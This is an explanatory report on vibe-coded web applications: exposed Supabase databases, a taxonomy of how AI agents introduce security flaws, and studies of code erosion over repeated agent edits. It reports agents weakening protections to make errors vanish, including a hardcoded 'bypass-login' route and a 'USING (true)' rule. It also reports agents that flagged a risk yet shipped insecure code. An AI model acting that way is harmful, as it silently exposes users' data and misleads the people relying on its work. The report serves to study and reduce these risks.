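In November 2026 Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, published a much larger analysis of Lovable projects with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt. It used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to identify 159,041 Lovable projects published between December 2025 and September 2026, after Palmer's CVE. Of these, 34,545 used Supabase. According to TrustList's *Study finds 24,664 Lovable-built sites hand out database rows*, 24,664 of them sent database records to any visitor as soon as the page loaded, with no login.

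Some of the 24,664 sites may send visitors only records that should be public, such as a shop's products or the clinics' opening hours. The researchers therefore used each site's public key to make additional read-only requests and looked for email addresses. They found them on 7,403 sites, 30% of the 24,664 and about 21% of the projects that used Supabase.

Crissy Field warns that the 30% is not a "confirmed data leak rate". Some of the email addresses may be test data or contact details that belong on a public page, and the researchers did not count personal records without an email address. The 7,403 would include a clinic that harmlessly listed its doctors' practice email addresses, but might not include one that exposed patients' names, phone numbers and diagnoses. The researchers say the two errors partly cancel out, but they couldn't measure how far.

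Some of what they saw was certainly not meant for the public:

- A German lifestyle forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles with full names and dates of birth, and more than 200,000 chat messages.
- Elsewhere there were over 1,000 records with passport numbers and expiry dates.
- A property application gave out AI-written summaries of internal emails about tenants.
- One provider exposed 280,000 emails that it had sent to its customers.

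The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had misused the data. They read only parts of each database, so the true amounts may be larger, and Common Crawl does not contain a representative sample of Lovable's applications. They also withheld the exact mistakes to avoid helping thieves. Cornelißen reports that Lovable called the issue an industry-wide problem and that its documentation still makes users responsible for securing their applications.

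Some evidence suggests that the problem is industry-wide. UpGuard, which sells tools for managing cyber risk, found 16,326 Supabase databases that it could read without a login, and more than half held personal data. It blames applications built by AI coding agents, according to Loupia (2026) in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. But it sampled about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, whether or not AI wrote them. According to a summary in Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, it tested each site by requesting a table called "users", so it would have missed a clinic whose table was called "patients". Earlier, DeepStrike had listed hundreds of organisations, including some large enterprises, that appeared to use Supabase in the same unsafe way. Vibe coding did not create this flaw, and neither survey shows how many of the affected applications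 have it because of AI.

From 30 October 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables reachable from the browser by default, though existing tables keep the access they had. The change should help people who start now, but the clinics' site would still be exposed if the agent had built it in the summer.

### Applications with no lock at all

Some vibe-coded applications are publicly accessible even though they were never meant for outsiders, a problem that database rules do not solve. In May 2026 Red Access, an Israeli cybersecurity company, told reporters it had found about 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Around 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* reports that the contents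 ranged from medical records to internal business documents.

Red Access came across these applications while looking for employees who used AI tools without permission. A typical maker would be someone who needed an internal tool, built one in an afternoon and shared the link with colleagues. The researchers said that applications on some of the platforms were public unless the user changed a setting. Google and other search engines had indexed many of the applications, so strangers could find them without knowing the link.

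The clinic manager might build a second, smaller application that shows the day's schedule on a screen behind the reception desk, with no login because only staff will use it. The manager would publish it, open the address on the office computer and see the schedule. The page would be public, although no prompt asked for that and no part of the code would be wrong in itself. Most of the 380,000 assets were presumably meant to be public, so the 5,000 are the ones to worry about. Even that figure is an estimate, because outsiders have to guess from a page's contents whether it was meant to be private.

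### Why the counts run from 1% to 91%

The share of examined applications that were affected varies widely between investigations, partly because the investigators looked for different things. Most of them also had something to sell.

| Who counted | Commercial interest | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | One author works at Microsoft, which sells coding and security tools | 200 deployed open-source web applications | Any exploitable flaw written by AI | 91.0% |
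| Crissy Field | Sells security audits | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | Email addresses readable without a login | 21.4% |
| Palmer | Works for Replit, a competitor of Lovable | Home pages of 1,645 showcased Lovable projects | Database access with missing or weak rules | 10.3% |
| UpGuard | Sells risk management | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | Tables readable without a login | 5.4% |
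| Red Access | Sells security products | About 380,000 public assets | Sensitive corporate data | 1.3% |

The commercial interests call for more caution with the headlines than with the raw findings. A vendor gains from choosing the largest number, and "24,664 sites hand out database rows" sounds much worse than it is. The open tables would be harder to invent, because anyone can repeat the test with a browser, and the Palantir engineer found the same weakness independently of Palmer. *Methodology*, from another security vendor, Escape, describes a broader scan that also guessed common addresses where an application might accept requests. The scan found more than 2,000 serious vulnerabilities in applications from vibe coding platforms.

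The gap between Deng's 91.0% and the other figures is so large for a simpler reason. The other four investigations looked at applications from the outside, without logging in, and mostly for one kind of flaw. Palmer's script didn't go past the home page. Deng's team read the code and counted every kind of exploitable flaw, including those that require an account to exploit. The outside scans would miss a flaw that let a logged-in patient of the clinics read another patient's appointment, or a receptionist browse another clinic's records.

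## How do security requirements get lost while an application is being built?

Deng and colleagues confirmed 1,186 flaws in 200 deployed applications, then tried to work out how each one had got into the code. For every flaw, two of them independently read the faulty code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, and described the cause in their own words. They merged their labels until further cases added no new kind of cause.

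This left eight "failure modes", which they assigned to four stages of building. In specification, the user describes the application and the agent plans it. In implementation, the agent writes the code. In iteration, the user and the agent test and change the application, and in deployment it goes public. Real projects move back and forth between these stages.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Flaws | Share | Critical or high |
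|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Demo-oriented design | The agent picks an unsafe method that is good enough to show | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Specification | Insecure instructions | The user's instructions ask for something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |
| Implementation | Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule that nobody stated | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| Implementation | Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
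| Iteration | Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers only part of the code | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Iteration | Function-fix side effects | A fix for an error weakens a protection | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| Deployment | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Deployment | Forgotten obligations | Nobody finishes a temporary piece of code | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |

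### Specification: designs meant for a demonstration

One of the audited applications held OAuth tokens, which let a program act in a user's account at another company without the password. A function called `securelyStoreTokens` passed them to another called `encrypt` and saved the result in the browser's local storage. But `encrypt` only converted the tokens to Base64, a way of writing data in 64 ordinary characters, and a comment beside it read "Base64, for demo". Base64 turns "clinic" into "Y2xpbmlj", and because it uses no key, anyone can reverse it with one line of code.

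Deng and colleagues distinguish this from unfinished work because the unsafe method was part of the intended design. The application works, so its owner has no reason to look further, and someone who read only the function names would probably feel reassured.

The clinic manager could get the same result with an innocent request, such as "I want to show this to the other clinics on Friday." The agent might add a few made-up patients, a staff password of `demo123` and a menu for switching between patient and receptionist. These are all fine for a demonstration. But if the other managers like the site and start using it on Monday, the menu and the password go live too, because the demonstration and the product are the same program.

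Much more rarely, the instructions themselves are unsafe. One project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds standing instructions for Claude Code, included an instruction to protect a secret key for OpenAI's paid services with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one further along the alphabet, so that the key could supposedly sit safely in the published code. The agent did this and explained the shifting rule in a comment beside the key. Applying the rule backwards turns the key's first characters, "ul-qtpl-", into "sk-proj-", a standard opening for OpenAI keys.

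Deng and colleagues found only nine such flaws, but they could recognise one only if the instruction behind it survived in a project file or a comment. A bad instruction typed into a chat window would leave no record there.

### Implementation: rules that nobody stated

According to Deng and colleagues, more than half of all the flaws broke a security rule that the user's request did not mention. These rules include scrambling passwords before storing them, checking input before using it, and enforcing permissions on the server.

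In the paper's example, an application took a response from an outside source, converted it to text and wrote it straight into the page with `document.write`. Browsers treat text in angle brackets as markup, so a `<script>` tag in the response would run as code in the visitor's session. The application skipped escaping, which replaces characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as plain text. With an ordinary response, the page looks the same with or without escaping. If a site also had the Base64 flaw, a script injected this way could read the stored tokens.

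The clinics' site is supposed to let patients move appointments. The agent writes a route (server code that answers one kind of request) that takes a booking number and a new time. The agent also shows the "Move" button only on a patient's own bookings, which the manager may mistake for protection. But anyone can send the request without the button, so the server has to check who owns the booking.

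These flaws were most common in access control and injection, because one omitted rule can affect many routes. They were the least likely in the table to be rated critical or high, but they were so numerous that they made up about half of all flaws with those ratings.

Hallucination, in which a model invents something and presents it as real, caused only 13 flaws. One application tried to encrypt its secrets with `crypto.createCipherGCM`, a function that does not exist in Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers. The call failed, but the error handling let the application carry on without effective encryption. The 13 flaws include only hallucinations that went unfixed. Deng and colleagues point out that most invented functions break something noticeable, so people fix them during development.

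### Iteration: old routes and quick fixes

Once a version works, the user starts asking for changes. In one application, the agent wrote a check called `validateApiKey`, which turns away requests without a valid key, and applied it to a new group of routes. It left 11 older routes as they were. Two of them appear in this shortened extract, with comments added:

```js
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)  // new routes: key required
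app.post('/extract-frames-scene', handler)    // older route: open to anyone
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)      // older route: open to anyone
```

A person who tests the new feature finds that it works with a key and correctly refuses requests without one. The reverse also happens, when an agent adds a route that lacks a protection the rest of the code already has. Suppose the clinic manager asks for a link that downloads the week's appointments as a spreadsheet, and the agent leaves out the login check. The manager is always logged in when using the link, so never finds out that it also works for people who aren't.

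Deng and colleagues attribute these flaws to memory. An agent can work out much from the prompt, the files it opens and the recent conversation, but it does not keep a complete list of the project's security rules. When asked for a new feature, it has little reason to open 11 old routes.

Agents also lose rules that the user has stated. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable the same scripted prompts for four small applications. The prompts asked for a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation and a changed feature, and the researchers checked each stage against expectations written beforehand. One application scheduled workshop speakers and had to limit each speaker to one slot. When a later prompt allowed several speakers per slot, all three systems dropped the earlier rule, although the two rules are compatible. The scheduler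 still appeared to work. The programs were small and the rule was not about security, but the pattern matches what Deng and colleagues inferred from finished code.

Security requirements also get lost when an agent fixes errors. One application in the audit, which covered only open-source projects, relied on Supabase to log people in, and Supabase was returning an error. The agent worked around it by adding a `bypass-login` route, with a username and password written into the code. People could then log in despite the error, but anyone could read the username and password. Deng and colleagues report similar fixes for blocked operations and for failures of CORS, the browser system that controls which other sites may read a site's responses.

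The clinics could run into this through row-level security. The agent turns it on before any rule gives receptionists access, so the staff schedule goes blank. The manager types "the schedule is empty, please fix it", and the agent applies the quickest fix, the condition `USING (true)`, which lets everyone read every row. The schedule comes back, so the manager has no reason to suspect a problem.

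### Deployment: what nobody came back to

In the most serious example, a login route looked up the account for the email address the visitor typed. The database had no password field yet, so the password check was left as a to-do, followed by the remark "For now, just log them in." Nobody went back to it, and the published application ignored the password, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

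Forgotten obligations account for only 50 flaws, but 90% of them are critical or high severity, because the temporary code is often a login or a permission check. Unusually, a non-programmer could have found the flaw in this example by typing a wrong password once, but a manager who tries only the right password sees a login that works.

Human programmers leave to-do notes too. Deng and colleagues think conventional teams catch more of them through requirement checks, code review and a final check before release, whereas a vibe-coded project may be live on the public web a few days after its first commit.

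The other deployment failures depend on what the user knows. One agent built a backup feature that exported the database to files, and relied on the user to exclude those files from Git, the system that records a project's history. The user published them on GitHub with the rest of the project, exposing people's names, email addresses and hashed passwords. An experienced developer would have added the backup folder to `.gitignore`, a file that lists what Git should leave out. This group also includes outdated libraries and unchanged default passwords.

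### The user only sees what is visible

In vibe coding, users write each prompt in response to what they saw in the last result. They can ask for a fix when they see an error message or a missing button, but a missing security check isn't visible, so it can stay missing through any number of prompts. The hallucination cases fit this explanation well, since most of the noticeable ones had disappeared before the audit.

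The same feedback can also cause existing protections to be removed. Users usually notice a security check when it blocks something, and when they are testing their own application, the block looks like a fault. In the blank schedule example, the manager sees that the rule mistakenly blocks the receptionist but never sees the strangers it keeps out.

In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed seven recorded coding sessions, totalling about 16 hours of video and 254 prompts, and 13 opinion videos about vibe coding. Three of the seven coders never read the code. One of the three, who had no formal programming training, did not open a single file in nearly five hours. Of this coder's 79 prompts, 43 contained copied error messages, including 31 in a row that contained nothing else. When unsure, the coder asked the model, "Is this error important? Do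 we need to fix it?"

Six of the seven also invented requirements as they went, in response to what appeared on the screen. One saw a feature working and asked for "a nice loading circle or something". This is a sensible way to decide how a screen should look, but it won't produce a requirement about who may read the database. Only two of the seven rejected any of the AI's changes.

One professional in the same group worked differently, checking the code after 28 of 54 prompts and trying out combinations of options. This person also asked the AI whether letting users add any header they wanted was a vulnerability, a question that takes some knowledge of security. (Headers are extra lines of information that accompany a web request.) The sessions also had an audience, and one streamer who accepted changes unread because "we are just full out vibe coding" might be more careful without one.

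In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) collected first-hand accounts from 101 blogs, forums and articles. Of the 132 accounts of how people checked their code, 36% described checking no more than whether the code ran. Another 18% described simply trusting the code, 10% described leaving the checking to the AI, and 29% described testing or editing the code by hand. These are shares of accounts, not of people, and they skew towards carelessness because the researchers excluded experienced developers who reviewed everything critically.

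Their later survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), compares 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups agreed to a similar extent that AI-generated code can look correct while hiding deeper problems, and all three typically ran the code to see whether it worked. But about 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, while some non-developers, and nobody in the other groups, said they never check. Non-developers were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. Most of these users would therefore learn little from a general warning that AI code may be flawed.

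*Vibe Coding in Software Development* found that pasting errors or logs into the next prompt is the most commonly described way of working, appearing in 57% of the sources that discuss workflows. But 69 of the review's 157 sources describe some kind of validation, such as automated tests. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) found tests in 52.8% of 335 GitHub projects whose makers call them vibe-coded, compared with around 90% of popular projects. Vibe coders seem to be using tests more often, as the share of these projects with tests rose from 42.9% in 2025 to 72.2% in late 2026.

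Tests can reveal a missing check, but only if somebody thinks to test for it. An agent that writes tests from the manager's request would test booking, moving and cancelling. Even a test aimed at security can pass for the wrong reason. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security problems, includes a system that should accept a change to its settings only if the request carries the current version number and an unused code. The agent repaired other checks but left the one for reused codes faulty. A test that sends the same request twice may get the expected refusal only because the version number is now out of date. A request with an old code and the current version number could still get through.

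### Testing the explanation

Deng and colleagues audited finished applications and Chou and colleagues watched people build applications, but neither group did both. No study here follows a missing check from the prompt that should have mentioned it, through the rounds in which nobody noticed, to an exploitable flaw. The audit also covers only flaws that remained in the finished applications, so it doesn't show how many the users or agents caught along the way. The feedback explanation is plausible and fits both kinds of evidence, but nobody has measured how many of the 1,186 flaws it accounts for.

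The failure modes have a similar weakness, because the researchers assigned them after the fact. The two labellers agreed closely, especially given that each made up labels independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they worked from the same evidence and could both be wrong about the cause.

The labellers also couldn't always see what the user had asked for. A hidden security rule is one that the user's request left out, but the labellers worked from code, commits and comments, where a request appears only if somebody saved it. A manager who asked for strict privacy and didn't get it could leave behind the same code as one who never raised the subject. Several of the other labels depend on a trace, such as a to-do note or the words "for demo". Without one, a flaw could easily be labelled a hidden rule, so the 55.5%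 may include some flaws that began as a shortcut or a forgotten task.

When a check is missing, the model may have lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it. Deng and colleagues classify hidden rules as "knowledge defects", a category that covers gaps in the user's knowledge as well as the agent's. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) partly tests which explanation holds for the agent. Andročec had Claude Opus 4.8 build six web applications twice, from prompts that were identical except that one ended with a general list of security requirements. The list was the same for all six applications and did not identify likely flaws in any particular one. The applications had 51 confirmed flaws without the list, 13 of them critical or high severity, and 24 with it, none of them critical or high.

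So the model could write much safer code than it wrote by default. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the list stated rules such as hashing passwords and checking each user's permissions, which would also help a model that didn't know them. The experiment is also small, with one attempt per prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on features inside large existing projects, naming the exact weakness in advance barely raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure.

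Some failures don't fit either explanation neatly. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its checks but was insecure. In 52 of them, the agent introduced a new flaw while working on something else. In the rest, it either didn't choose a suitable defence or identified the requirement but implemented only part of the protection. Deng and colleagues also re-ran some of the original tasks, and the agent sometimes pointed out the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. So in at least some of the "knowledge defects", the model probably had the knowledge and didn't use it.

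## What happens to a program's architecture when no person decides it?

Unlike a security check, an architecture can't be left out of a vibe-coded program. The clinics' site has to store its appointments somewhere, and some code has to fetch them. If the manager's prompt doesn't cover these choices, the agent makes them, often within minutes and without mentioning them.

One such choice is how to keep the clinics' records apart. Suppose the agent has correctly guessed that receptionists should see only their own clinic's patients. It could put everyone's appointments in one table and add a filter, such as `WHERE clinic_id = 7`, to each query (a request to the database). The schedule page, search box, reminder emails and monthly export would then each need their own copy of the filter. Or it could write the condition once, as a row-level security rule, which the database would apply to every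 query, including those an agent writes next year.

The manager can't tell these designs apart by using the site. On the first day only one clinic has patients, so even a page with no filter shows the right ones.

### Forty filters or one rule

Suppose the site has 40 queries that touch patients' data, and the agent has a 99% chance of getting the filter right in each, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one leaks another clinic's records is about 33%. If the site grows to 80 queries, that chance rises to about 55%. To keep it at 1% with 40 queries, the agent's error rate would have to be about one query in 4,000.

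Real mistakes are not independent. An agent often copies an existing query when it writes a new one, so it repeats missing filters as well as correct ones. If all 40 queries were right or wrong together, the chance of a leak would be only 1%, and it can't exceed 40% however the mistakes are related. Unusual queries, such as the monthly export, are probably the riskiest because the agent has less to copy.

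The single rule has drawbacks too. A mistake in it affects every page. Some legitimate uses span clinics, such as a yearly report for the whole group, and someone has to think through an exception for each. But a person can test one rule in one place, and a forgotten exception leaves an empty page that its users will notice.

Changing from filters to a rule after a year would mean finding all 40 queries and working out which ones were meant to include data from more than one clinic. The choice counts as architecture because it takes this much work to reverse, even though the manager never knew there was a choice.

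### What agents build when the prompt leaves it open

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, call this "vibe architecting". They surveyed six coding tools and identified five ways in which architectural decisions escape review:

- The choice of model matters, because different models write differently structured code.
- An agent that divides its work among sub-agents also divides the program into parts.
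- Without explicit rules, an agent falls back on habits from its training data.
- Templates fix the framework, the database and the login system in advance. For example, Lovable's designers had already decided that the browser would query the database directly.
- The tool determines how the program connects to other services.

A team might discuss each of these for days. An agent settles them together in seconds and leaves no record of its reasons.

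As an illustration, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times from different prompts. A prompt for a chatbot that answers from a list of common questions produced 141 lines of code in two files. A prompt for answers in a fixed data format produced 472 lines in four files, including code to check the answers and retry when they were malformed. A prompt for a chatbot that can search a knowledge base, look up accounts and hand over to a person produced 827 lines in six files, with a small database.

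The paper describes this as an illustration rather than proof. Each version was built only once, and the prompts asked for different abilities, so the programs would be expected to differ. But the comparison shows how half a sentence about looking up accounts can add several components that the user didn't choose, each of which can fail or leak.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it keeps the features the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a task management service six times, three times from a prompt that listed only the features and three times from one that also described an architecture in ordinary prose. Every attempt produced all 25 routes. The agent always built what Canedo calls a flat system, in which all the code shares one data store, when the prompt listed only the features, but it usually built separate services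 that each managed their own data when the prompt described an architecture.

An AI judge gave the versions with a description 8.42 out of 10 on average and the others 5.08. Much of that gap was inevitable, because two of the judge's four scores measured how closely the code followed the described architecture, which the agent had not seen when it wrote the other versions. The score for general code quality is a fairer comparison, and it was also higher with a description, at 9.00 against 7.33. A flat design may be sensible for a small task list, but on the clinics' site it means that each of the 40 queries needs its own filter.

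Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe running into this problem in *Context Before Code*. Their small team at Tampere University in Finland used AI to build two systems, one of which lets several organisations run separate projects on a shared platform, much like the clinics. Before starting, they had written down that one project's data must not be accessible from another, but the first routes the AI wrote left the project filter out of their database queries, and the developers had to add it.

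The team reports that isolation rules and role checks were "usually absent unless explicitly specified" in both systems. This is one experienced team looking back on two projects, and they don't count how many queries lacked the filter. But their test would work for the clinics too. They created several organisations and tried to reach one organisation's data from another, through the pages and by sending requests directly.

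### Extending the same program again and again

A poor structure does little harm until somebody has to change the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents by having them extend their own code repeatedly. It has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program for the first checkpoint. At each later checkpoint it gets new requirements and its earlier code, but no memory of the conversation in which it wrote that code.

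The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, such as which commands it accepts and what it prints. The agent chooses the internal structure and never sees the tests. Many earlier benchmarks started agents with code that people had written, or replaced the agent's work with a correct solution between steps, so agents never had to build on their own early decisions.

In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, and the second adds two more languages. The third adds searches that match the structure of code as well as its text, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds another three languages. The agent doesn't know at the start which requirements will follow, and neither would a clinic manager. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version will have to rewrite much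 of it, while one that gives each language its own component can add more components.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. One is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as copying a list item by item for no reason.

Their other measure is a narrow version of structural erosion, which describes how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. (A function is a named block of code that other code can call.) It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no branches plus one. Each function then gets a "mass", and erosion is a share of the total:

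- mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- erosion = mass of the functions with a complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the booking program has one big function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × √100 = 160. It also has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 160. Only the big function is above the threshold, so erosion is 160 ÷ 320, or 0.50.

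The manager now asks for a waiting list, which takes eight more branches. If the agent adds them to the big function, that function might grow to a complexity of 24 and 144 lines, giving it a mass of 288 and raising erosion to 288 ÷ 448, or 0.64. If the agent writes a separate function with a complexity of 9 and 49 lines, erosion falls to 160 ÷ 383, or 0.42. The waiting list works the same either way, but in the first case the next change has to go into a function that is harder to follow.

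### What the agents' programs turned into

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested passed every test for a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. When the researchers counted only the tests for new requirements, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the checkpoints. On the tests of core features, which are closest to what a demonstration would show, it passed 66.8%.

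Across the models, the share of checkpoints passing the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times. Poor structure may have caused some of this, but the later features may also be harder. The benchmark doesn't have an agent add the same late feature to a well-organised program for comparison.

The decline in the code itself is clearer. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The first version used a standard component to read the user's options. By the last version, the agent had replaced it with handwritten code that handled each of seven options in two nearly identical ways, and had never moved the repeated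 code into its own function.

Human-written code also gets messier with age, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents' checkpoints | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
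| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and 2.0 times as eroded, and only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. The increases per step are less comparable, because a checkpoint adds a substantial feature whereas a commit may change only a few lines. The verbosity measure is somewhat biased against AI, since the researchers based some of its patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem and shows almost as large a gap.

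Better instructions improved the code at the start, but in most cases it still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate as without them. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of checkpoints at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A prompt that made the agent write a plan first had similar but weaker effects on the code. Both prompts raised the cost.

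### Sixty changes to one web address

If instructions lose their effect, a stricter architecture might hold up better. Sagenschneider (2026) tested this in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* by having Claude Opus 4.8 add 60 business rules, one at a time, to the part of a sample application that registers pet owners. The rules covered things like the format of phone numbers and what counts as a duplicate household.

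The application came in two versions. One used Spring, a common Java framework, where the agent could put each new rule anywhere, typically in one growing block. The other used OfficeFloor, a framework in which a program is a chain of small functions, so a new rule normally becomes a new link. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor and so had an interest in it doing better.

The agent worked under five conditions. In four of them, it got the bare request, a plain-language request for well-structured code, an automatic check that sent poorly graded changes back once, or the formula behind that check. In the fifth, another AI reviewed the structure of each change and the agent then revised it. Ten runs of each combination produced 6,000 changes in all.

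The total complexity of the finished programs varied little, by 7% to 20% depending on the measure, but its location varied much more. In the Spring version, the most heavily changed file received 34% of all changes with bare requests and 12% when the agent had the formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the figure was 11% with no instructions and hardly moved until the AI reviewer merged related functions, which raised it to 15%. So OfficeFloor's stricter architecture kept changes spread across files without supervision.

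But it did not keep the program correct. The table shows how often all the rules so far still worked, averaged over the last 12 changes.

| Condition | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 26.7% | 32.5% |
| Request for good structure | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| Automatic check | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| Formula in the prompt | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| AI reviewer | 3.3% | 12.5% |

The individual figures are unreliable, because most runs ended either near zero or quite high, and two of the tests were ambiguous. But at least 98% of new rules worked when the agent added them. The failures came from the agent breaking earlier rules while adding later ones. The workshop scheduler, for example, lost its limit of one slot per speaker. The AI reviewer looked at structure and did not prevent this. On the clinics' site, one of the 60 rules might be that a patient can cancel only their own appointment, and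 a manager trying out rule 60 would have no reason to retest that earlier rule.

The tidier version was not easier to work on either. Sagenschneider asked a fresh agent to read each finished program and list its rules, and it found slightly more of them in the Spring version. Changes to the Spring version were also 48 seconds faster and $0.15 cheaper on average. He reports these results although they favour the competing framework. They come from one program per architecture and only 60 changes, so Spring's advantage might reverse in a longer project.

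### Real projects that adopted agents

These experiments give agents an empty folder or an artificial list of changes. Two studies instead looked at what happened to existing open-source projects after their developers began using agents, compared them with similar projects that showed no sign of agent use, and reached different results.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 that had not, dating each adoption by when Cursor's settings files appeared. In the first month, developers added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The paper also estimates that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later work, which would explain part of the lost speed.

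*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) found no such harm to architecture. The study followed 74 Java projects that had adopted agents and 77 that had not, for six months before and after adoption. A tool counted architectural "smells", which are warning signs in how a program's parts depend on each other. For example, the booking code might need the reminder code, which in turn needs the booking code, so that nobody can change one without the other.

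The number of smells rose by 1.1%, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so the result is indistinguishable from no change. The amount of code grew by 12.8%, so smells per line fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, since the old smells were all still there and the projects had only added code around them.

Both studies could be right. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts, though nobody has tested this. They also point out that the code in the Cursor projects grew by 28.6%, so the 30% rise in warnings mostly reflects the amount of code. Code growth doesn't explain the 41% rise in complexity as well. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker.

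We can't learn much about the clinics' site from either study. An agent would decide the site's architecture on the first day, whereas the Java projects were more than six years old on average and people had long since decided theirs. Larsen and Moghaddam note that the effect may differ in new projects. Their tool also checks only which parts of a program use which others, so a missing clinic filter on the booking page would not lower the program's grade.

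### Writing the architecture down

One remedy is for a person to make the architectural decisions and write them down for the agent. Many developers do this in a context file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads at the start of every session.

Canedo's main experiment tested how to write such guidance. He described the same architecture for the task service in five formats:

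- ordinary prose
- diagrams with a numbered list of constraints
- OpenAPI, a formal listing of the addresses a program answers
- C4, a notation that describes software in nested levels
- contracts in the programming language TypeScript, which are outlines of the code that the agent must fill in

Six models each built the service three times from every format. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the test, averaged between 8.33 and 8.50 across the formats, so the format made no real difference. It mattered more for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a third of the required routes from prose and all of them from the TypeScript contracts. With three attempts per combination, the smaller differences could easily be chance, since two of Sonnet's attempts from the same format scored 9.50 and 7.25.

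This is good news for a manager who can write only plain English, but Canedo's prose contained much more than a manager would know to write. It named seven components and specified which could communicate with each other and which data each one owned, so anybody who could write it would already have designed the program. A manager could still write "staff at one clinic must never see another clinic's patients" and leave the agent to find a structure that enforces it. Canedo did not test such partial guidance, although it is probably the most that someone without training could give.

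More rules can also make the code less likely to work. Canedo cites *Constraint Decay*, an experiment by Dente and colleagues, in which adding architectural constraints to a fixed set of requirements lowered agents' performance by an average of 30 percentage points. Constraints can conflict with features, too. In Canedo's task service, a new comment had to trigger a notification to the person responsible for the task, but the comments component was not allowed to look up that person through the tasks component. Some attempts found a clean solution, while others quietly broke the rule. The clinics would face a similar conflict when a patient asks to move an appointment from one clinic to another.

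Written guidance can be wrong, too. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the actual code. The files were mostly accurate about where things are. Of 41,090 references to a file or folder, about 5% pointed to something the researchers' program couldn't find, and after checking samples by hand they estimated that only 2.2% were real errors.

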